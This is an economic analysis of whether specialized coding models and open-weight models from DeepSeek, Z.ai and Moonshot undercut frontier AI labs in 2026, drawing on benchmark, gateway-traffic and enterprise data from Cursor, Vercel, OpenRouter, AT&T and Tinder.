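A specialized model loses its lead in quality when a general model first scores at least as high, and its lead in price when a general model does so at no greater cost per task. Measuring how long either lead lasts requires the same test throughout, preferably from someone with no stake in the result. This is difficult because tests change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, its index now uses newer tests than it did in May, so Composer 2.5's score of 62 is not comparable with current ones.

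CursorBench offers a rough comparison between Composer 2.5 and frontier models. At launch, Cursor reported that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, ahead of Opus 4.7 (61.6%) and GPT-5.5 (59.2%) at their default settings but behind both at their highest (64.8% and 64.3%). That partial lead ended about three weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. According to Cursor, Fable 5 scored 64.2% at its low setting and 72.9% at its highest.

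The price lead lasted longer but shrank. The next table compares two versions of the test. Cursor made the second version harder by adding problems on following instructions and using advanced tools. Each setting of a model has its own rank.

| | CursorBench 3.1 | CursorBench 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5's score | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Composer 2.5's rank | 9th | 34th |
| Composer 2.5's cost per task | $0.55 | $0.44 |
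| Cheapest other model that scored at least as high | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort |
| That model's cost per task | $4.37 | $0.82 |

In May, a customer who wanted Composer's quality from another supplier had to pay about eight times as much. By August, they had to pay about twice as much, though the change in the test may account for part of the drop. If Cursor's costs refer to its fast version, which is the default, the standard version would have kept a much larger cost advantage.

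Harder tests can expose a specialized model's limits. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares scores on two versions of a test of whether code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. SWE-2, apparently the latest of Cognition's own coding models, scored 50.0% on the older version and 23.9% on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell less, from 54.6% to 45.5%. Against five leading general models, SWE-2 ranked third on the older version and last on the new one. However, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder also lost more than 20 points, so specialization is not the only possible reason for SWE-2's drop.

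Cursor soon moved toward a general model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, began training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much computation. Their first joint release, Grok 4.5, came in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). It scored up to 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2, but Cursor admits that some of its own code had accidentally entered the training data.

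Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed the purchase. A week later Elon Musk promoted Grok 4.6's score of 70.8%, the highest on CursorBench, at $2.81 per task (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals*, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build on November 30 but kept its agent harness. The harness, which fits the agent to programmers' work, thus remained in use after Composer had lost its lead.

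### AlphaFold as a contrast

Some specialized models have had no general-purpose rival. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report accuracy close to that of laboratory experiments in most cases. Those experiments can take months or years.

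Belova and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a precedent for specialized models. It is a good precedent for problems with their own kind of data and a clear measure of success. But AlphaFold did not undercut a more capable AI product, because none existed, so its success does not support a forecast of low-end disruption.

### The six questions applied to specialized models

BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 do not meet the first condition for low-end disruption, because their makers wanted better answers than general models gave, not cheaper ones. Composer 2.5 does meet it, because it scored slightly below the best general agents and cost a small fraction as much per task. Within weeks, the release of Fable 5 showed that incumbents were still improving.

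There is less evidence that programmers had more capability than they could use, since some may have chosen Composer only because they could not afford a better model. Cognition writes that models still misjudge what users want and ignore unstated constraints, so people have to step in. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has an interest in calling the problem unsolved, but the best model in its comparison scored only 45.5%.

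Incumbents could respond, and OpenAI's Luna soon offered similar quality for about twice Composer's price, although OpenAI's profit on it is still unknown.

Composer's gains on hard repairs show that it moved upmarket, and version 2.5 had the same token prices as version 2. To go further, Cursor needed SpaceX's computing power, and Grok 4.6 at its highest setting cost about six times as much per task as Composer 2.5. That was still only a sixth of the price of Fable 5 at its maximum setting, so Grok 4.6 kept some of the cost advantage. But Grok 4.6, the product that reached the top of the market, was not a specialized model built on another developer's base model, as Composer was.

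These comparisons don't show that incumbents lost revenue. According to The Batch's article, general models from Anthropic and OpenAI had "captured the market" for software engineering, though specialized models still have a place. Cursor's sales are an especially poor measure of the incumbents' losses because Cursor sold access to their models alongside its own.

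## Open-weight models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

Many customers use open-weight models unchanged and pay a supplier to run them, whereas Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further to make Composer. Customers buy closed models the same way, unchanged and run by a supplier, so the two kinds compete directly on price and quality. Gateways pass customers' requests on to many suppliers, so they see part of this competition. Two of them, OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, have published figures on what their customers use.

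### OpenRouter's traffic in 2025

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models processed about a third of the tokens, and the team thought the share had settled at roughly 30%. Chinese models' share of weekly traffic rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the year, more than those of the next three open-weight developers combined.

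Larger models drove this growth, taking share from those with fewer than 15 billion parameters. However, OpenRouter cannot count the small models that many companies run on their own machines.

About 52% of the open-weight traffic was roleplay, meaning interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters. Another 15% to 20% was programming. Closed models' share of all roleplay traffic fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late 2025. This looks like displacement from the bottom of the market, but price was not the only reason. Open-weight models often have looser content filters, and about 15% of roleplay tokens involved adult material. For customers who want that material, a model with looser filters is the better product. Closed models kept most of the programming work, and Anthropic took more than 60% of the spending on it for most of the period.

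Aubakirova and colleagues also compared models' prices with their use and concluded that demand responds weakly to price. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, so a model at half the price would get about 4% more. However, they compared different models, and the expensive ones are usually better. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cost 37 times as much per token as the small Qwen 2 7B and had about 8,500 times as much use. If buyers want both quality and low prices, the two effects partly cancel out. The comparison shows that a low price is not enough to attract customers, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if one supplier cut its price.

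Being good enough at launch does not ensure that a model keeps its users. Of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, about 40% were still active five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues found no group that loyal to Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick, which they describe as good enough at launch but never at the frontier. This is a problem for Christensen's theory, in which an entrant needs its low-end customers to stay long enough to pay for its next product. DeepSeek was unusual in that some of its users left and later came back.

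### Vercel's index in 2026

Vercel sells tools for building websites and applications, and its gateway mostly serves applications already in use. The first report in its monthly series, *AI Gateway production index*, found growing use of open-weight models but no loyalty to the companies that made them. The April to July figures below come from two later Vercel reports, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two shares.

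| Month in 2026 | Open-weight volume share | Open-weight spend share | Price of other tokens relative to open-weight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | At least 3 times |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

In July, for example, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, so average spending per token was about six times as high for the other models (91.4/64 compared with 8.6/36).

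The volume share kept rising after that. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a one-day record of 62% for August 22, and heise online (2026) reported in October that the share had passed 70%.

Vercel counts as open-weight only the tokens that four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) process on their own models. This excludes Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen and any Kimi model that another supplier runs, so the true share is higher. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, without accounting for discounts. It revises old figures too, and Kitson gives April's volume share as 13%, not 11%.

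The choice of gateway matters even more. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in December 2025 open-weight models accounted for less than 10% of Vercel's volume and about a third of OpenRouter's. Vercel's narrower definition explains some of that difference, but the two services also have different customers.

### V4 Flash at the cheap end

DeepSeek's V4 models arrived on Vercel's gateway in May. The cheaper one, V4 Flash, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. A request with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 0.07 cents, less than half as much as on OpenAI's Luna. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of volume rose from under 1% to 17% in one month, while its share of spend was about 1%. Vercel infers from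 these purchases that customers had tested V4 on their own work and found it good enough. This is plausible, since other cheap models had never grown so fast, but Vercel did not observe the tests.

DeepSeek first displaced other cheap suppliers. In April, much of the traffic from coding agents went to xAI and MiniMax. In May, both dropped sharply and DeepSeek took 49% of that traffic. MiniMax's models are also open-weight, so part of this was one open-weight supplier replacing another. Between April and June, DeepSeek gained about 22 percentage points of the gateway's total volume, but open-weight models as a group gained only 18, so the other open-weight suppliers lost about 4.

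In June, Google's models processed 57% of the tokens for personal assistants and 54% of those for education, but less than 2% of those for coding agents. In July, Google's share of personal-assistant tokens fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Google's share of all tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 24% in June and 11% in July, when V4 Flash alone processed more tokens than all of Google's models combined. V4 Flash can't account for the whole decline, because Vercel describes Google's April volume as a surge that later subsided.

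V4 Flash handled almost a fifth of July's tokens at a sixteenth of the average price, so it accounted for only about 1.2% of spending.

DeepSeek also did not visibly move into more valuable work. In May, Anthropic's coding tokens cost about 31 times as much as DeepSeek's, yet customers still spent 70% of their coding budgets on Anthropic. By July, DeepSeek's share of coding tokens had fallen from 49% to just under a third, and Anthropic's share of coding spending had passed 80%.

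### GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 in agent work

Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Both companies built their models for agents that do long tasks, a much more lucrative market than personal assistants. Back-office agents, for instance, accounted for 5% of the gateway's tokens in June but 14% of its spending.

GLM 5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and its daily volume grew 50-fold in its first two weeks, from a very low base. K3 was the eighth most used model on the gateway by the end of July. Requests to K3 were about 12 times as long as requests to K2.5, and by the end of the month they were as long as those to Opus 4.8, so customers were evidently giving it similar work. Vercel calls this demand "new rather than diverted" because Moonshot's older models lost little volume, but K3 could have taken the work from another company's models.

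Open-weight suppliers gained volume but hardly any revenue until GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Their developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July. Customers paid over 11 times as much per token for these two models as they paid DeepSeek.

The incumbents' share of spending fell as a result, but their revenue on the gateway did not, because total spending rose 37% that month. The table sets June's total at $100 and uses Vercel's published shares.

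| | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | $100 | $137 | +37% |
| Open-weight models | $4 | $12 | Almost tripled |
| All other models | $96 | $125 | +30% |
| Anthropic | $61 | $89 | +46% |
| The other three of the four largest American labs | $34 | $33 | About level |

Spending on models outside the open-weight group thus grew by about 30%, and nearly all of that growth went to Anthropic. The other large American companies, including OpenAI and Google, together earned no more than they had in June, although the market had grown by more than a third. Vercel attributes most of the four labs' loss of share to Google.

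July looks better for the incumbents than it was because Anthropic's most expensive model, Claude Fable 5, was available for only a few days in June. Anthropic released it on June 9, suspended it on June 12 to comply with an American export-control order, and restored access on July 1. Fable 5 then accounted for 13.2% of July's spending, or $18 of the $137. Without that $18, spending outside the open-weight group would still have grown by about 12%.

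It is less clear whether spending on the other models rose or fell in August. The average price per token fell 23.2% and the open-weight share of spending rose to 14%, so total volume would have had to grow by about 38% for spending on the other models to stay level. Volume had grown 59% in July but only 29% in June, so either outcome is possible.

### What happened to the price advantage

The discount on open-weight models shrank as they moved into harder work. V4 Flash was 20 to 50 times cheaper than comparable Anthropic models, and GLM 5.2 was about 5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8. By September 1, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model cost 30% as much as Fable 5 and 60% as much as the highest-scoring closed model. The highest-scoring closed model therefore cost half as much as Fable 5. It was probably Claude Opus 5, which Kitson describes as costing about half as much per token.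 If so, Anthropic's cheaper model had reduced the discount at the top of the market from 70% to 40%.

Vercel's figures are consistent with this. In July, open-weight suppliers other than DeepSeek handled about 11% of the tokens. If DeepSeek still had about 1% of the spending, the others received between 7% and 8% of it, so their average token cost about half as much as one from outside the open-weight group. That saves real money for someone running agents all day, but the price is still far above V4 Flash's.

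K3's size is a reason to expect higher costs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1 and almost three times as many as K2.5. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. If K3, like K2.5, uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, it may need far less computation than its size implies. But whoever runs it still has to hold all the weights in memory and find enough customers to keep the GPUs that hold them busy. Although K3 is open-weight, very few companies could run it themselves.

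None of this shows what K3 costs Moonshot to run. The company could be earning a healthy margin or selling at a loss to win customers. Open weights limit the margin somewhat, because a rival supplier could run K3 and undercut a price far above cost, but losses are harder to rule out. The price advantage is still there after the move upmarket, though much smaller, and the cost advantage that Christensen's theory requires remains unproven.

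K3 might also need more tokens than Opus 4.8 for the same work. Their requests are similar in length, which is weak evidence against this, but K3 would also make more requests if it made more mistakes.

### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in the summer of 2026 range from about four to six months. Mozilla reports two comparisons dated September 1. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader and two behind Fable 5. On a similar index from Epoch AI, it was five points behind the best closed model. The average gap on that index is eight points, which corresponds to about four months of progress.

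Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) gives a longer lag for GLM 5.2, which scored about as well on the Artificial Analysis index as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had six months earlier. Activant wrote in August but treated GLM 5.2 as the leading open-weight model, so its estimate may not account for K3.

The gap is easier to interpret as a difference in task length. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would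 reach about 7 hours.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks of under eight hours. That is too generous, because a model's limit is the task length at which it fails half the time, and a business would rarely accept that failure rate. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models' task length doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends fitted to so few models are a weak basis for that forecast.

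The September comparison also came just before newer frontier models became available. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 the same day, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Vercel's gateway two days later. Mozilla itself notes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

Even a short lag can matter when customers upgrade quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, only about an eighth of it is left after four months. By the time an open-weight model matches a frontier model, most of the frontier model's work has already moved to newer models. Some of that work will have moved to better models rather than cheaper ones, so only part of the shift helps open-weight suppliers.

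### Customers who can leave at any time

Customers of Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their traffic between models. In July, 81% of all tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier.

This makes the gateway a poor guide to how fast the whole market can shift. People who sign up for a gateway want to be able to switch, while companies with direct contracts or staff chatbot subscriptions will move more slowly. Traffic that goes straight to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google never appears in the index. Easy switching is also a risk for the entrants, since another supplier could overtake DeepSeek just as DeepSeek overtook Google in less than three months.

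Other evidence is thinner. Fortune (2026) reports that frontier models' share of use at American businesses fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to data from Ramp, a platform for managing company spending. This supports the shift toward cheaper models, but not necessarily toward open-weight ones, since OpenAI sells cheaper models too. Databricks, a data and AI company, tracks thousands of enterprises and uses a wider definition of open-weight models that includes Llama, Gemma and GPT-OSS. By November it listed GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, successors to two of the three models, among those its customers used.

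Lambert, who maintains a public collection of figures on open-model adoption, calls all existing measurements of it "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft probably run many open-weight models for their customers, but Lambert has not seen them report that use separately.

### Two entries into the market

V4 Flash entered at the bottom of the market, and GLM 5.2 and K3 entered much nearer the top. The answers to the six questions differ for each model.

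| Question | V4 Flash | GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did it start worse and cheaper? | Yes | Cheaper, and only months behind |
| 2. Were incumbents still improving? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Were customers oversupplied? | Probably, for simple work | Little sign of it |
| 4. Could incumbents respond, and did they? | OpenAI did, Anthropic did not | Anthropic had a cheaper model within weeks |
| 5. Did it move upmarket and keep its cost advantage? | No | It started there, with a smaller price advantage |
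| 6. Did incumbents lose revenue? | Google may have | Anthropic did not, at least through July |

The main evidence that V4 Flash was a worse product than Anthropic's models is that customers paid Anthropic 31 times as much per coding token.

The evidence on overshoot also differs between the cheap and expensive ends of the market. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at a higher price than Gemini 3.0 Flash, and most customers stayed with the older model. At the end of the month, the new model had 7% of the Flash family's tokens and the old one had 90%. These customers had a better model available and did not think it was worth the extra money. In September, buyers of frontier models were more willing to pay for an upgrade. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models.

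That eagerness has limits. Nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back in August, and more of them switched to Opus 5 than to any other model. Those that chose Opus 5 gave up some capability to save money, as oversupplied customers would, but they went only one step down and stayed with the incumbent. In July, a quarter of the larger teams reduced their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter increased theirs by at least 20%. The teams that reduced their costs had mostly been paying more than average, and the teams that increased them had mostly been paying less, so some customers of cheap models evidently traded up because they wanted more than those models could do. Judging whether the cheaper model did the job equally well requires evidence from individual companies such as AT&T and Tinder, because gateway figures don't measure it.

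Anthropic's response to V4 Flash resembles the retreat that Christensen describes. Its cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of that average. Anthropic left the bottom of the market to others, and between June and July the average price of its tokens rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average for all other suppliers. OpenAI used GPT-5-Nano to compete for cheap work. In Christensen's account, the retreat is a mistake only if the entrant follows the incumbent upmarket.

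Open-weight models as a group appear to have moved from cheap to expensive work in three months, but DeepSeek, which had won the cheap volume, did not move with them. Other companies sold the expensive models. DeepSeek also earned too little from its low-end foothold to fund much of a move upmarket. Moonshot fits the theory of low-end disruption better, because its earlier model K2.6 had competed in the cheap tier before K3 entered the expensive one. Even so, K3 nearly matched the frontier models at a lower price when it arrived, which in Christensen's terms is a sustaining entry like R1's.

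The revenue figures support that reading so far. Anthropic's share of spending on coding agents rose after GLM 5.2 and K3 appeared, when it should have fallen if those models were disrupting the company. Anthropic still took 64% of all spending on the gateway in August. Google is a better candidate for an incumbent being disrupted, since it lost both volume and spending share in work where cheap models were good enough, though it may have gained some of that work only during April's surge.

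Vercel's July data give little support to Patience's argument that open-weight models hold down incumbents' prices. The average price per token fell 13.6%, but it would have barely changed if customers had used the same mix of models as in June. The drop therefore came from customers choosing cheaper models, not from lower list prices. This calculation does not capture private discounts.

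## AT&T and Tinder: do customers need less than frontier models offer?

The telecommunications company AT&T and the dating app Tinder have said more about how much capability their work requires than the gateway figures show. According to the South Korean newspaper article *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026), the Financial Times described both on September 27, 2026, in a report on American companies turning to open-weight models to save money.

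Tinder's annual rate of AI spending rose from about $1 million in January to $10 million by July. Vinay Kuruvila, the company's chief technology officer, did not want another tenfold increase and began sending some requests from non-technical users to open-weight models. Kuruvila also considers frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

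### What AT&T moved to cheaper models

AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that open models handled 20% of the company's AI use in May and 40% by early September, and that it aims for 70% within a year. It uses American models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, not the Chinese ones it has studied. Cost is the main motive, but Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports that Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, also wants control over the company's data. Some of the shift might therefore have happened even without savings.

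Open models explain only part of what AT&T has saved. In Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*, Mark Austin, a vice president in AT&T's data office, says that daily use rose from about 8 billion tokens last year to more than 45 billion while costs stayed relatively flat. The average token therefore costs about 82% less. If 40% of the tokens go to open models, 27 billion a day go to closed ones. Even if the open models were free, the average closed-model token could cost at most about 30% of last year's average to keep total costs flat. So AT&T must also have saved heavily on closed models, for instance by choosing cheaper ones or adding easier work.

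AT&T built its own router, which weighs quality, speed and cost at each turn of a conversation and passes hard prompts to a premium model. *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026) reports that only a small percentage of the company's tasks need the newest models. Routing cut the cost of coding and some other advanced work by up to 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. AT&T saved more, 80% to 90%, in certain applications by replacing closed models with open ones, perhaps because more of the advanced work still needs a premium model.

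Austin's method for finding applications to move to open models gives better evidence of what customers need than these totals do. AT&T has about 150 AI applications in production. Austin estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to ten months, so an application that still runs on a closed model from over a year ago should now work on an open one, perhaps with a slightly different prompt. Such applications use about 25% of AT&T's tokens. The company evidently did not need to upgrade them when better models came out, so they probably require less than the frontier offers. AT&T also found seven applications that need no generative AI at all, mostly because they only sort items into a few fixed categories.

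OTel, a version of Gemma that AT&T trained for telecommunications, is a counterexample to the claim that customers need less than frontier models offer. AT&T built it because most large general models did not know enough about the field to get things right.

Continued use of a premium model also doesn't prove that a task requires it. Suppliers store the text they have already processed in a conversation and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it, but a customer who changes models loses that discount. Suppose a conversation has reached 100,000 tokens, and input costs $5 per million tokens on a premium model and $1 on a cheap one. Ignoring new text and output, the next turn costs 5 cents on the premium model and 10 cents on the cheap one, which has to process the whole conversation again. Each later turn costs 5 cents on the premium model and 1 cent on the cheap one, so switching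 saves money only if the conversation lasts at least three more turns.

### Why "good enough for 90% of tasks" is not yet overshoot

Kuruvila estimates that frontier models are good enough, which is a weaker claim than that they offer more than Tinder can use. The 90% includes any task that Astra can barely do and a cheaper model cannot, and Astra has no excess capability on such a task. Kuruvila also said that Tinder would have no reason to buy expensive closed models if open-weight models caught up, which implies that they had not yet caught up for all of this work.

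The other 10% may be worth a lot of money. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, and each one that a model completes saves $20 of labor. A better model that raises the completion rate from 90% to 95% completes 50 more tasks, worth $1,000. The company should be willing to pay up to $1 more per task for it, even if the old model costs only 10 cents per task. If the company can predict which 100 tasks the old model will fail, it should pay up to $10 extra for each of those and nothing extra for the rest.

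Companies also choose which tasks to give to AI, and they seldom assign work that current models would fail. The share of assigned tasks that a frontier model can handle will therefore usually look high. Companies add new kinds of work when a better model makes them possible, so the share could stay near 90% through several generations of models.

### Oversupply on a task, for a customer and across a market

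Whether customers have more capability than they need depends on whether the question is about a single task, everything a customer does, or a whole market.

| Level | What would show oversupply | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One task | In blind comparisons the customer does not prefer the better model, or will not pay a little more for it | AT&T left older models in place for some applications |
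| One customer | The customer stops buying frontier models, does not return after a price cut, and has no harder work for them | AT&T and Tinder still buy frontier models |
| A market | So many customers do this that the best model no longer earns a higher price | In September, many of OpenAI's customers paid double for GPT-6 Astra |

Frontier models offer more than AT&T needs for many tasks, but apparently not for all of its work. The company plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models flat in the coming years, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. If AT&T had no use for better models, it would let that spending fall.

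AT&T has also begun limiting some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, The Information reports, and Meta, Uber and Walmart have set similar limits. The limits show that employees wanted more AI than their companies would pay for. But the extra use may not have been worth its price, since employees do not pay for the AI they use and those at Meta had been competing to use as much as possible.

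Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, reports that spending on Anthropic's flagship model was leveling off in August as cheaper models proved capable. The title exaggerates, since customers were still spending money on the model. Spending could have leveled off because customers had all the capability they needed or because they could not afford more.

### How many everyday questions need a frontier model

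In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested how much ordinary use requires a frontier model. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 local models, which can run on a user's own machine. About half the questions were real requests to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems. The local models successfully answered 88.7% of all the questions.

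That figure appears to assume that someone always picks the local model that answers each question best, but a real router has to choose before it has the answers. The best single model averaged 71.4%. Having many models to choose from raises the score even when all of them are guessing. On one of the tests, each question has ten options, so if ten models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 65% of the time.

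The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, is also far too large for most laptops. Qwen3-8B, which fits the usual definition of a small model, averaged 57.5%. For the ChatGPT requests, another language model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a tie counted as success, so the local models did not have to match the best closed models. The main results also cover only single questions, whereas small models do worst on long tasks.

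The change over time is more relevant to disruption theory. The share of questions that local models could answer rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. That looks like the start of overshoot, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a fixed set of questions, so their results don't show whether customers' needs also grew.

### What customers choose to pay for

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied customers' choices of models on OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It rated models with an index that combines several tests. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less.

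Customers' needs varied widely by type of work. The models they used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while those working on search engine optimization (making websites easier to find) paid $1.40. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses, frontier models' extra capability does not justify its price, which amounts to oversupply on those tasks.

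But customers' standards also rose. The model behind the median token scored 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 at the end of the year. The average price per token stayed roughly constant, even though the price of any given level of capability fell steeply. If customers had already had more capability than they needed, they would have stayed at the same level and paid less. Instead, they mostly bought better models at about the same price per token.

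Test scores also don't measure everything customers value. At the same index score, open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones, yet they processed only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Either the closed models were better in ways the index did not measure, or customers had other reasons to avoid open-weight ones, such as privacy concerns or poor support.

Some customers may have bought more capability than they needed because using one model was convenient. On Azure, about half of companies used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others relied on one for more than 90% of their use. A company that uses a frontier model for everything overpays for its easy tasks. Once it starts routing those tasks to cheaper models, its use of frontier models can drop sharply without any change in what its hardest work requires. Part of AT&T's shift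 may be a one-time correction of this kind.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated that when one supplier of an open-weight model cuts its price by 10%, its sales of that model rise by about 12%. Some of that increase comes from other suppliers and models, so total use rises by less. The researchers therefore doubt that a price cut raises total spending in the short run, though they think it could over a longer period, as companies find new uses for AI.

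Some cheap models seemed to create new use. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, other leading models lost little or no traffic, although xAI had subsidized its model and offered it free in one popular coding app. By contrast, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gained about as many tokens of use as the older model lost.

### Work that frontier models still fail

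Companies that save money on AI often use more of it, as AT&T has. Uber reduced its cost per request by 34%, and its total cost has stayed flat since March despite much higher use, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. But new uses are not necessarily hard. A company that summarizes ten times as many phone calls needs more tokens, not a better model. Evidence that customers need more capability has to come from valuable work that current models fail at.

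*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides such evidence. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid people to do, at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

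Clients with this kind of work need more than frontier models offer, because even the best model fails 58.7% of the time. They also have good reason to pay for a better model, since Fable completes about twice as many projects as Opus. This result is consistent with Kuruvila's 90%, which describes tasks that Tinder gives to AI, whereas the index uses whole projects that clients gave to people. But the score has risen so quickly that the index may soon show little unmet need.

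Frontier models can offer more than customers need for simple tasks and still fall short on the hardest ones. AT&T has both situations, because an open model can write its call summaries but its router still sends advanced coding to a premium model.

### Companies that tested open-weight models and held back

*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes three companies that were considering open-weight models in August 2026 but had not moved much work to them.

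SmartBear, a software company, had spent a year and a half exploring uses for AI without worrying much about cost. It was now testing whether open-weight models could handle some of its prompts for less. The cybersecurity company Tanium found that an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab matched closed models on some tasks. But Tanium still had to decide on rules for using the model, and was unsure about offering customers Chinese models, which its technology chief said tend to perform better. Smartsheet, which makes project management software, mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon. It might send simple tasks to open-weight models later but preferred frontier models for now.

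Most of the obstacles at SmartBear and Tanium had little to do with capability. A company that switches has to choose, set up, test and perhaps fine-tune a model before it saves any money. Suppose this costs $200,000 and reduces the AI bill by 80%. A company with Tinder's $10 million bill would recover the cost in about nine days, but one that spends $100,000 a year would need two and a half years. Smaller customers may therefore keep using frontier models for tasks that cheaper ones could do, so their reluctance to switch is weak evidence that they need the better model.

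Setup costs could also help explain why open-weight models process so many tokens but have so few business customers. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI through the spending platform Ramp paid for services that run open-weight and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. This percentage counts each business once, even one as large as AT&T.

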